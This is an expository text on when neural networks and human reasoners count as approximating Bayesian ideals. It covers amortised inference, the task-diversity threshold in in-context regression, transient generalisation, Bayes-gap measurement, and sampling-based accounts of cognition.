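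Binz and colleagues illustrate it with a biologist who finds three members of a new insect species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. They assume that species' average lengths follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of 13.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. This is a little below the three insects' average because most species are smaller.

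The researchers trained a network on simulated species instead of giving it this formula. For each sequence of lengths, the network output a forecast and a standard deviation, and training rewarded it for assigning a high probability to the next insect's length. After training, its forecasts were close to the exact ones. The training examples had made the network behave as if it had a prior of 10 cm, although no line of the program specified one.

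*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a network like this can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions built into its training mixture. On an island where insects averaged 30 cm, even a perfectly trained version of the insect network would underestimate their length, especially when given only one or two measurements.

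Statisticians already use amortised inference. *TabMosaic* (2026) describes prior-data fitted networks, which train on synthetic tables and then fill in a missing entry of a real table by using the other rows as context. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026), Yan, Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated datasets to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. It returns an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty for a new dataset in about 0.02 seconds.

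"Amortised" refers to when the work happens. It leaves open which steps the network takes during the pass.

### How many tasks it takes to generalise

A network that minimises its training loss should behave like the memorising predictor, because the training set contains a limited number of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that trained networks often don't behave this way.

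Each task was a linear regression defined by a list of eight hidden numbers, *w*. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs *x* and a target *y*. The target was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the corresponding number in *w*, plus some noise. The network had to predict each target from its inputs and the earlier examples. The researchers drew *M* lists from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the network only on those lists, and varied *M*.

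Both ideal predictors have exact formulas, which are easiest to see when *w* is a single slope. Suppose the network has seen one example, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the data but pulls the slope towards zero. Its estimate is

*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 0.25)

which is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The memorising predictor averages the training slopes, weighting each by exp(−*E*/0.5), where *E* is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far. If the training slopes were −1 and 2, their errors would be 2 and 1, their weights 0.0003 and 0.135, and the estimate 1.99.

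With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from that predictor and towards ridge regression. This improved its performance on new tasks but left its training loss higher than necessary.

Training the network on more sequences from the same tasks helped it memorise them when there were fewer than about 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384). Surprisingly, with more than about 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768), the extra training made the network even more like ridge regression, although by then it had seen roughly 4,000 sequences from each task. Raventós and colleagues call the number of tasks at which this change happens the task-diversity threshold.

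They tested some mundane explanations. One was that the network might remember the training tasks only vaguely, so they built a memorising predictor with a blurred memory and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it. Another was that the network might need more training, but the threshold stayed where it was when they trained smaller networks for four times as long. Increasing the length of *w* from 8 to 32 raised the threshold only modestly, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶, although the memorising predictor needs vastly more tasks to cover the longer lists.

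In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also studied transformers that learned linear functions, but measured task diversity by something other than the number of tasks. They too found a transition from specialised to generalising solutions.

Raventós and colleagues call the generalising behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it isn't ideal for the *M* training tasks. But ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal method for the distribution those tasks came from, so whether the network counts as Bayesian depends on which prior the investigator uses.

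### Generalisation that fades

A network can also generalise for a while and then stop, which researchers call transient generalisation. Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks first moved towards ridge regression, then towards the memorising predictor as training continued. Singh and colleagues had found the same pattern in a classification task, also in 2023. Their network learned to classify an item by copying the label of a matching item earlier in the sequence, but lost this ability after enough training.

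The result of comparing a network with an ideal can depend on when the investigator tests it. The same network, trained on the same data, could look like a generalising predictor one day and a memorising predictor a week later.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a rational analysis of training to explain why a network would learn the generalising solution at all, and learn it first, when the memorising solution has a lower loss. The paper reports this pattern in three families of tasks.

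| Task family | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball drawn from an urn with several types of ball | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well each fits the draws | Counts each type of ball and adds a small constant to each count |
| Linear regression | The target for a new input | Averages the training lists, weighted by how well each fits the examples | Ridge regression |
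| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an item in the sequence | Uses the labels of similar items from training | Uses the labels of similar items in the sequence |

To place a network between the two predictors, they use a measure called relative distance. Let *h* be the network, *G* the generalising predictor, *M* the memorising predictor and *d* a measure of how far apart two sets of forecasts are. Then

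relative distance = ½ + [*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)] / [2*d*(*G*, *M*)]

which is 0 if the network matches *G* and 1 if it matches *M*. In the urn example, with forecasts of 0.176 and 0.100, a network that forecast 0.157 would have a relative distance of 0.25.

Relative distance can mislead when used alone. A network that forecast 0.9 would be far from both predictors, but its relative distance would be 0, the same as a perfect match with *G*, because its distance from *M* exceeds its distance from *G* by the full distance between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances. In all three families, the network was close to one predictor or the other under most conditions. More tasks moved it towards *G*, and more training at a moderate number of tasks moved it towards *M*.

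### Weighing loss against complexity

Their explanation treats the two predictors as rival hypotheses and training as evidence. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The log of the odds in favour of memorising, after *N* steps of training, is

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) · Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*ₘ^*β* − *K*₉^*β*)

and the memorising predictor's weight is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*η*)).

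The term before the minus sign is the evidence for memorising. Δ*L* is how much worse the generalising predictor does on the training tasks, so each sequence favours memorising by that amount on average. A perfect learner would get *N* times as much evidence from *N* sequences. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, so the researchers replace *N* with *γN*^(1−*α*).

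The rest is a prior in favour of simple solutions. *K*ₘ and *K*₉ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The ideal measure of a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length in general, so the researchers estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard compression programs and taking the smallest result. A memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

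Suppose the complexity term is 12 and the evidence term has reached 8. Then *η* is −4 and the memorising predictor has a weight of only 2%. With *α* at 0.5, four times as much training doubles the evidence term to 16, which raises *η* to 4 and the weight to 98%. In this pattern, called transient generalisation, the network starts with the simple solution and switches to the memorising one when the evidence outweighs the prior.

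In this example, the two terms are equal after 2.25 times as much training, since √2.25 × 8 = 12. If more tasks doubled the complexity term to 24, the switch would take nine times as much training, so doubling the complexity would quadruple the time. More tasks also make the two predictors more alike on the training data, which reduces Δ*L* and delays the switch further. The model therefore predicts that the time to transience grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

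Wurgaft and colleagues fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* to the networks' forecasts under some conditions and tested the fitted model on others, without looking at the weights. Across 72 combinations of task, network width, sequence length and task size, the model predicted the networks' forecasts well, with an average *R*² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and 92% agreement for classification. In the urn task, the time to transience grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

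### What the model explains and what it fits

The model explains more than a curve drawn through the same points would. Δ*L* and the two complexities come from the predictors alone, and only three numbers are fitted to the network's behaviour. An earlier method by Park and colleagues also described networks as mixtures of predictors, but it fitted the mixture separately for each condition. Applied to many of these experiments, it would have required more than 900 fitted numbers and predicted nothing about a new condition.

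The model also explains why a network might generalise instead of memorising, which had looked like a failure to optimise. A sensible learner that initially favoured simple solutions would do the same.

The head start is an assumption. Other research supports the idea that networks prefer simple solutions, but Wurgaft and colleagues say that their link between a program's length and its difficulty for a transformer is crude, and they call this a crucial limitation. They found that wider networks memorise more and have lower fitted values of *β*, which they take to suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that increasing the size of small networks raised the threshold. But the model could fit the wider networks only if *β* fell, so the fall describes the effect of width without explaining it.

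The correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. Under most conditions the network is firmly on one side of the boundary, so a model that put the boundary in the right place would score well even if it got the details of the switch wrong. The test of the time to transience is more demanding. For that experiment, the researchers used a training schedule they had found to keep networks closer to the predicted path, but in the last two observations the networks still moved towards memorisation more slowly than predicted.

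Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two predictors because earlier work had shown that networks resemble them. The model doesn't cover very early training, when other predictors fit better, and it doesn't reproduce the early period when Raventós and colleagues' networks were still approaching ridge regression. In the model, more training always favours memorising. The researchers tested it on sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work.

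The two teams disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues report that networks trained on enough tasks only move closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task even with many tasks, and argue that the threshold marks where the switch becomes very slow. A finite experiment can't show that a network will never switch, but under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula one might never do so, because the time to transience approaches infinity as Δ*L* approaches zero.

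The model describes an average of two forecasts, but a real network need not contain two predictors and an averaging step. A single procedure that produced intermediate forecasts would fit equally well.

### Measuring the gap

Two papers from 2026 measure how far a network is from the ideal, not only which ideal it is closer to. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a network's average squared error into two parts:

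error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's forecast and the ideal one. The posterior variance is the error of the ideal forecast, which no network can avoid. In the urn example with a uniform prior, the posterior variance after 5 ones in 32 draws is 0.0042. A network that forecast 0.20 instead of 0.176 would have a Bayes gap of 0.0006, so most of its expected error would come from not knowing the urn's composition.

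One study tested a transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks for which the ideal answer could be calculated exactly. The gap between the transformer's answers and the ideal ones shrank with more training sequences and with longer ones. A formula combining the number of sequences and their length accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while either one alone accounted for 3% or less.

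The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof that the gap between the network and the ideal answer shrinks applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. It also assumes that training finds the best available weights, and it covers only the network's outputs. Another proof limits how much the gap can change when the inputs shift slightly, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will match the ideal answer on unfamiliar inputs.

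Feder and Urbanke measure the gap in bits, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the derivation above. Most of their sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the previous token. In the hardest case, each token stands for a hidden pair of symbols, and each symbol in the pair follows its own chain. The table that maps pairs to tokens changes with every sequence, so the predictor has to infer the pairs anew for each one.

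After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor loses 0.038 bits per token more than a predictor given the exact source. Against the same baseline, an otherwise ideal predictor that ignores the pairs loses 0.124 bits more, two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits more, and eight-layer transformers with more training lost about 0.040 bits more. The two-layer transformers did no better than the predictor that ignores the pairs, which suggests that they had not learned the pairs. Comparing them only with the ideal predictor would not have suggested what they were missing.

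They also used the ideal predictor to forecast how networks would behave outside the training conditions. In one test, they scrambled the token labels so that the pair structure the network had learned no longer applied. An ideal predictor that kept assuming that structure would eventually lose 2.237 bits more per token than necessary, and a longer sequence would not reduce this excess. The transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits per token. In another test, they changed the source mid-sequence without any signal. Changing both halves of the pair should add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as changing one half. It added 0.350 bits to the transformer's loss.

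These results are stronger evidence than a good score on the training problem, because training pushes a network to match the ideal predictor on that problem but not to make the ideal predictor's mistakes on a new one. However, Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two halves separately and in the same way would show the doubling. Their networks were also small, with at most 26 million weights, and their largest alphabet had 64 symbols.

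### What a match in outputs leaves open

A match can depend on which inputs were tested. After 16 ones in 32 draws, both urn predictors forecast 0.50, so a network that matches one of them on balanced sequences also matches the other. Telling the predictors apart requires sequences on which their forecasts differ, such as those with 5 or 10 ones.

A small average gap can hide large errors. A network that is off by one bit in one context out of 200 and perfect in the rest has an average gap of 0.005 bits, the same as a network that is off by 0.005 bits in every context. If the rare context matters, the investigator has to test it separately.

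For a language model trained on ordinary text, there is usually no exact ideal to compare with, since nobody can list the tasks behind the text or say how common each one is. Feder and Urbanke suggest that some of their results should still hold qualitatively. For example, a model's training assumptions should continue to hurt its predictions on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt is. This would predict the direction of the effect but not its size in bits.

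Even an exact match on every input would show only which function the network computes, not how it computes it. A network could produce the urn forecast (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) from two counts, without representing a probability for each possible urn. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge this limit in their own results, writing that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". In regression, a network whose forecasts match ridge regression might solve the equations directly or approach the answer through a series of small corrections, and the forecasts alone can't show which.

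## When a sampling procedure counts as approximating an ideal posterior

An investigator can compare a network's forecast with the ideal forecast because both are numbers. The comparison is harder when a system gives different answers to the same question. For example, someone driving to the airport chooses a road rather than reporting a probability, and may choose a different road tomorrow. If she takes the bridge on 70% of days, and the posterior probability that the bridge is faster is 0.7, she may be sampling from the posterior, or she may have a habit that happens to produce the same frequency.

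Cognitive scientists have argued for years about when sampling counts as approximate Bayesian inference. Most of the argument is about people, but it applies to any system with random outputs, including a language model that makes probability judgements.

### Why the exact posterior is often out of reach

The sum in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for two hypotheses, but in many problems each hypothesis has several parts, and the number of combinations grows rapidly. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, give the example of sorting objects into groups, which can be done in 5 ways for three objects, 115,975 ways for ten, and more than 50 trillion ways for twenty. The number of possible causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which, grows even faster. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*,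 count 25 diagrams for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. Someone who learns gradually would also have to redo the sum with each new piece of evidence.

Sampling-based inference avoids the sum by drawing a manageable number of hypotheses at random, in exact or approximate proportion to their posterior probability, and using those in place of the whole distribution. The difficulty is drawing from a distribution that nobody can calculate.

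### Drawing from a distribution nobody can calculate

Suppose the bridge and the tunnel are each faster on half of all days. This morning the radio reports a crash near the tunnel. The station broadcasts such a report on 7% of the days when the bridge is faster and 3% of the days when the tunnel is. The posterior probability that the bridge is faster is (0.07 × 0.5) / (0.07 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5), or 0.7. This case is easy to solve exactly, so it is a good check on the sampling methods.

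Importance sampling draws from another distribution that is easy to sample, then weights each draw to correct for the difference. The weight is proportional to the hypothesis's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the one sampled. If the statistician draws from the prior, this ratio is P(*h* | *d*) / P(*h*), which by Bayes' rule equals P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d*). P(*d*) is the same for every hypothesis, so she can weight each draw by its likelihood. Ten draws might produce six bridges and four tunnels. Their total weights are 6 × 0.07 = 0.42 and 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, so the estimate for the bridge is 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. With more draws, the estimate would approach 0.7.

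Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one hypothesis to another, and each step depends only on the current hypothesis. In one common version, the program proposes a move and compares prior times likelihood for the two hypotheses. It always accepts a move to the hypothesis with the larger product, and accepts a move to the other with probability equal to the smaller product divided by the larger. From the tunnel it always switches to the bridge, and from the bridge it switches to the tunnel with probability 3/7. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance. If *x* is the share of steps spent at the bridge, then 3*x*/7 = 1 − *x*, so *x* is 0.7. The program uses only the ratio of the products, so it never needs P(*d*).

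The early steps depend on the starting point. If the program starts at the tunnel, its probability of being at the bridge is 1 after one step, then 0.57, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.71. Statisticians therefore discard the first steps, called the burn-in. Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so they often keep only, say, every tenth step of the rest. Gibbs sampling is a version for hypotheses with many parts. It redraws one part at a time while holding the others fixed, for example by taking one object out of its group and reassigning it. It can't start until all the data are available.

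A particle filter keeps a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles, and updates them as each observation arrives. It extends each particle to cover the new observation, weights the extended particles by how well they fit, and draws a new set from them using those weights. A filter with a single particle keeps building on one hypothesis. When sorting objects, it would place each new object in a group at random, in proportion to the posterior probability given the groups so far, and never move an earlier object.

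When the draws are independent and come from the posterior itself, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of draws. If a draw of the bridge counts as 1 and a draw of the tunnel as 0, each draw has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of *k* draws has a variance of 0.21/*k*, so the typical error is about 0.46/√*k*. This is 0.046 with 100 samples, and halving it takes 400 samples.

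### Good decisions from bad estimates

The driver only has to choose a road, so she doesn't need to estimate 0.7 accurately. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) show in *One and Done?* that very few samples can be enough for such a choice.

Let *p* be the posterior probability of the better option, and *q* the probability that most of her samples favour it. She is right if she takes the better option and it turns out to be correct, or if she takes the other and that turns out to be correct, so her accuracy is

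*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and her accuracy is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, *q* is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and her accuracy is 0.61. A driver who knew the posterior would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time.

| Samples | How often she takes the bridge | How often she takes the faster road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
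| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% |
| Exact posterior | 100% | 70% |

A driver who uses a single sample makes choices that match the posterior best, but she does worse than anyone who uses more. As the number of samples grows, her estimate gets closer to 0.7, while the frequency of her choices moves away from it. So a 70/30 split in someone's choices is evidence that they used very few samples, and more samples bring the driver closer to the posterior only in her estimate.

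Vul and colleagues find that, in a choice between two options, extra samples help most when the posterior probability *p* of the better option is about 0.7. Near 0.5, extra samples don't help, and near 1, the first sample usually picks the better option. If every value of *p* is equally likely, decisions based on one sample are 67% accurate, those based on three are 70% accurate, and those based on the exact posterior are 75% accurate.

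Samples also take time. Suppose acting on a decision takes one second, each sample takes another tenth of a second, and each correct decision earns a dollar. In 100 seconds, someone who guesses at random makes 100 decisions and earns $50 on average. With the driver's posterior, someone who draws one sample per decision makes 91 decisions and earns about $53, and someone who draws three makes 77 and earns about $47. An ideal reasoner would earn more than the one-sample strategy only if it computed each posterior in less than about a third of a second.

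The best number of samples depends on how much mistakes cost. If a wrong answer loses a dollar, a decision-maker earns about $15 with one sample and about $18 with five, the best number in this case. Vul and colleagues average over all values of *p* and find that, even with this penalty, one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They suggest that a ratio near ten is realistic for most laboratory tasks, but call this speculation.

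### Evidence that people use few samples

Bayesian models often predict a group's average answer much better than they predict any individual's answers. Vul and colleagues describe work by Noah Goodman and others in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. For each item, the share of people who chose category A closely matched a Bayesian average over all possible rules. But each person's seven answers were more consistent with one another than they would be if that person were averaging over the rules.

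Suppose one rule puts all seven items in category A and has a posterior of 0.7, while its only rival puts them all in B. If people averaged the rules and answered each item at random with a 70% chance of A, only 8% of them would put all seven items in A. If each person drew one rule and stuck to it, 70% would. In either case, people would choose A 70% of the time on every item. Goodman's data looked as if each person had drawn one rule or a few.

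In the other main example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers matched the ideal ones, and the spread of answers matched the spread of the posterior, as if each person had drawn an answer from it.

A simpler explanation, which Mozer, Pashler and Homaei proposed in 2008, is that each person knows about only a few cakes. People would then differ because their experiences differ, and a group's answers could resemble the posterior even if nobody in the group had that posterior. Vul and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they asked people to guess the prices of products several times. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices did, which could mean either that people reused their samples or that they had narrow beliefs.

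They prefer the first explanation, partly because of earlier experiments in which people answered the same question twice. The two answers were less alike after a longer delay and in people with poorer working memory. Narrow beliefs alone wouldn't obviously produce either pattern. This is decent evidence that people draw more than one answer from a wider range, but it doesn't show that the range is the correct posterior.

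Vul and colleagues also don't think people always use few samples. People seem to use many more, or the whole distribution, when they judge how likely something is or control their movements.

### Learning categories with one particle

Sanborn and colleagues studied a specific procedure using Anderson's rational model of categorisation. In the model, a learner sorts objects into clusters, without a fixed number of clusters, and uses them to predict each object's category label. At one setting of the model, a new object's prior probability of joining a cluster of *M* objects is *M*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of objects so far, and its prior probability of starting a new cluster is 1/(*n* + 1). If the first two objects share a cluster, the third joins them with probability 2/3 before the learner considers what it looks like.

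Anderson couldn't sum over every possible clustering, so he used a shortcut that puts each new object in its most probable cluster and never moves it. Sanborn and colleagues changed one step, drawing the cluster at random in proportion to its posterior probability, which makes the procedure a particle filter with one particle.

They tested it on an experiment in which 40 people saw 16 objects and then divided them into two groups. The first eight objects emphasised one pair of features for some people and a different pair for the others. The order of the objects does not affect the model's exact posterior, but 62.5% of people divided the objects by one of the features emphasised early on. Anderson's shortcut produced this effect every time, the single particle 63% of the time, and 100 particles 52% of the time.

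This is good evidence that people don't use Anderson's shortcut. It is weaker evidence that one particle describes them better than 100, because with only 40 people the gap between 62.5% and 52% could easily be due to chance.

A second comparison used categories in which one item looks as if it belongs in the other category. People misclassify this item at first and then learn where it belongs. Individual runs of Anderson's shortcut showed no such learning, because the item always stayed in its first cluster. With the single particle, the item sometimes moved to a new cluster when it came up again, and the timing of the switch varied between runs, as it does between people.

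### What the claim has to predict

The claim that a sampling procedure approximates the posterior can be used to excuse almost any result unless someone specifies what would count against it. It is informative if an investigator can check the following.

| What should hold | In the driver's case | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| With unlimited samples, the procedure converges on the posterior | Her estimate for the bridge settles at 0.7 | It settles at 0.6 however many samples she draws |
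| The errors from a small sample are the ones the theory predicted in advance | With one sample, she takes the bridge on 70% of days, at random | She takes the tunnel on a fixed rota |
| The output shifts by the right amount when the prior or the evidence changes | If the bridge is normally faster on only one day in five, she takes it 37% of the time after the same report | She still takes it 70% of the time |
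| The system gets closer to the ideal when it has more time, memory or samples | She takes the bridge more often when she has time to think | Extra time makes no difference |

A mathematician can prove that a procedure converges without observing anyone. The last row concerns what the driver does with more resources, which takes an experiment to find out. Anderson's shortcut has no proof of convergence, because it keeps a single clustering and always takes the most probable next step. A single-particle filter doesn't converge either, but it belongs to a family that does as the number of particles grows. In a small example, Sanborn and colleagues found that 100 particles gave a result almost identical to the exact posterior. The average of many single-particle runs was also close, but slightly biased because no run can undo an earlier choice.

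The cake study bears on the third row because it varied both the type of event and the time already passed, and the answers shifted roughly as they should. For the fourth row, Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly bet on one of two outcomes. People tended to choose the likelier outcome more consistently when more money was at stake, and the stakes correlated at 0.61 with the estimated number of samples.

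That correlation is weaker evidence for sampling than it seems. Vul and colleagues assumed that people were sampling, then estimated the number of samples from how consistently they chose the likelier outcome. People who were only more attentive when more money was at stake would also seem to use more samples.

### What convergence leaves out

A guarantee about unlimited samples has little bearing on someone who draws two. Mozer and colleagues wrote that they would have considered the sampling account much the same as the Bayesian one if people had turned out to use 20 samples each, but argued that using only two makes it a different account.

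Vul and colleagues reply that two samples can be the best policy once the time and effort of thinking are counted. This reply is resource-rational, since it looks for the best procedure a limited system could run, and it includes the procedure in the statement of the problem. It answers the charge that drawing two samples is irrational, but it doesn't make two samples a good estimate of a distribution. Anyone who relies on it should therefore claim only that the person makes good use of a few draws from the posterior, not that the person has approximated it.

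Vul and colleagues define a sample as an exact, independent draw from the posterior, which a Markov chain might need thousands of steps to produce. They cite later work suggesting that when the computation for each step is taken into account, the best policy is to stop the chain early and accept some bias. The errors would then depend on where the chain started, and the simple formula for accuracy would no longer apply.

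Rare disasters are a more practical problem. In Russian roulette, the gun fires with probability 1/6. A player who imagined three outcomes at random would miss the fatal one 58% of the time, and might conclude that the game was safe. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops a similar idea, that overweighting extreme events may be a rational use of limited time. That may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Sampling can now explain why people ignore rare events, if they sample from the posterior, or why they exaggerate them, if they take the stakes into account, so a researcher has to say beforehand which to expect.

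### When approximation is as hard as the exact answer

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) object to the common assumption that approximation makes an impossible calculation possible. Their main example is finding the most probable explanation of some evidence, where each of several hypotheses is either true or false and the explanation is the most probable combination. With 30 hypotheses there are about a billion combinations.

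This problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability is at least *q*, for any *q* between 0 and 1.

Sampling has the same problem. Suppose the evidence rules out all but one of the billion combinations, and a program draws combinations at random from a uniform prior. It would need about a billion draws, on average, to find the one that fits. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that computing posterior probabilities is intractable in general, even for sampling algorithms.

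Programs that use these algorithms often run fast and work well, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on inputs for which the problem is tractable anyway. They recommend stating which inputs the model is meant to cover. For example, the exact most probable explanation is easy to find when the dependencies between variables are close enough to a branching tree.

The objection still allows some uses of sampling. According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, there are distributions that a computer can sample quickly but, under reasonable assumptions, cannot calculate quickly. Sampling would be well justified for a posterior of that kind. But whether a given posterior is of that kind depends on the specific problem, and can't be inferred from the sampler's convergence in the limit.

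"Approximate" also needs a definition. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, distinguishes several. An answer might have nearly the highest probability, resemble the best answer in its content, or rank among the most probable answers. An answer can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, an explanation of someone's symptoms could be almost as probable as the best one but name a completely different disease. Kwisthout argues that all the versions he considers are intractable in general.

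### Matching the ideal without Bayes' rule

Two counts are enough to produce the ideal urn forecast, and simple rules can produce other ideal answers too. Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, cite a 2009 demonstration by Maloney and Mamassian. It shows that in tasks where people combine two sources of information, a linear rule with the right weights performs as well as a Bayesian observer, and so does a suitable lookup table.

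Suppose someone judges the width of a block by sight and touch. The visual estimate is 50 mm with an error variance of 1, and the touch estimate is 60 mm with a variance of 4. If all widths are equally likely beforehand, the ideal estimate weights each source in proportion to one over its variance. The weights are then 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch, and the answer is 52 mm. A system that always used these fixed weights would get the same answer without representing any uncertainty.

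The ideal calculation and the fixed rule can give different answers when conditions change. If fog raises the variance of sight to 4, the ideal weights become equal and the ideal answer is 55 mm, but the fixed rule still gives 52. A person who moves to 55 immediately is doing more than applying fixed weights. The test has to come before any feedback, because a system could learn new weights for foggy days by trial and error.

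No finite set of tests can rule out a lookup table, because the table could already contain the right answer for fog and every other condition tested. But the table needs another entry for each new combination of conditions, and its defender must explain how the entries got there. If a system handles many combinations it has not encountered before, a table is a poor explanation of how it does so.

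### Starting from the procedure

A sceptic might argue that if people follow a simple procedure, a researcher could describe that procedure without mentioning the posterior.

In Bramley and colleagues' model of causal learning, the learner keeps a single causal diagram and makes small changes to it as evidence comes in, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow, without storing all the old evidence. They compare the learner to Otto Neurath's sailors, who rebuild their ship at sea one plank at a time. The model would explain why people in such tasks stick with a diagram after a better one is available and why, when they do change it, they fit it to the latest evidence and neglect what they saw earlier. Adding random noise to Bayesian predictions doesn't produce these habits.

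Across three experiments, this model gave the best overall fit. But people differed a lot, and a much simpler rule that involves no posterior was a strong competitor. Under that rule, roughly, the learner draws an arrow from whatever they have just switched on to whatever comes on as a result.

Bramley and colleagues still use the posterior. They took their procedure from methods for approximating Bayesian inference, and they describe it as a possible compromise between accuracy and effort. They also judge "sticking too long" to be an error by comparing it with the posterior. Someone who began with the procedure could describe the same behaviour but would need another explanation of why it usually leads to a reasonable diagram.

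If someone follows the simple rule, though, the posterior is useful for judging her performance but adds nothing to a description of what she does. We would be justified in saying that she approximates the posterior only if her judgements also responded to changes in the prior and the evidence in ways the simple rule doesn't predict.

### Too many adjustable parts

The charge that rational analyses are just-so stories is harder to answer for sampling theories. Besides the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood, the theorist chooses the algorithm, the number of samples and how samples are turned into answers. If the exact posterior fits the data badly, an approximation based on some combination of these choices may fit better.

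Sanborn and colleagues give an example of the problem from their own work. They tried raising each probability to a power before sampling, which favours the more likely options. For example, squaring the driver's 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, which become 0.84 and 0.16 when rescaled to add up to one. With this change, 100 particles produced about the same order effect as one particle without it, so they don't conclude that people use a single particle.

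A good response is to compare the methods over many settings instead of only at the best one. On the categories with odd items, Sanborn and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings, and the single particle fitted people's answers better than Anderson's shortcut on every one. On a set of six classic problems, it fitted better on only 58% of settings, though its best fit was still better than the shortcut's, with a total squared error of 0.24 against 0.31. An earlier team had reported an error of 0.18 for the shortcut, but Sanborn and colleagues couldn't reproduce it. They found that the shortcut's results could depend on how precisely the computer stored numbers, because the two best clusters sometimes had almost equal probabilities and the shortcut always chose the more probable one.

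The evidence for drawing clusters at random is fairly strong, and that conclusion still holds when the settings change. Any conclusion about the number of particles depends on the settings, and the evidence for a particular number is weak.

### What the posterior is for

Even people who accept a Bayesian model disagree about what it reveals. Zednik and Jäkel describe three views.

Realists think the structure of the model is also the structure of the mechanism. They argue that if people combine sight and touch almost ideally, the brain must represent probability distributions and apply something close to Bayes' rule to them, because otherwise the model's success would be a miracle. They also argue that neurons could easily implement Bayes' rule, because a circuit can combine two distributions just by adding activity if its neurons' firing varies in a particular way. Zednik and Jäkel find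 the evidence weak. The linear rule can produce near-ideal behaviour without applying Bayes' rule to distributions, and Bowers and Davis have argued that the firing patterns are also consistent with non-Bayesian accounts and are less common than realists suppose.

Instrumentalists use the model to predict behaviour and take no position on the mechanism. This is safer, but Zednik and Jäkel complain that it gives researchers no systematic way to get from the model to the procedure. Instrumentalism is also easy to confuse with the more extreme view that the mechanism doesn't matter for explaining behaviour. Jones and Love attacked that view in 2011 under the name "Bayesian Fundamentalism", and Chater and colleagues replied that nobody held it.

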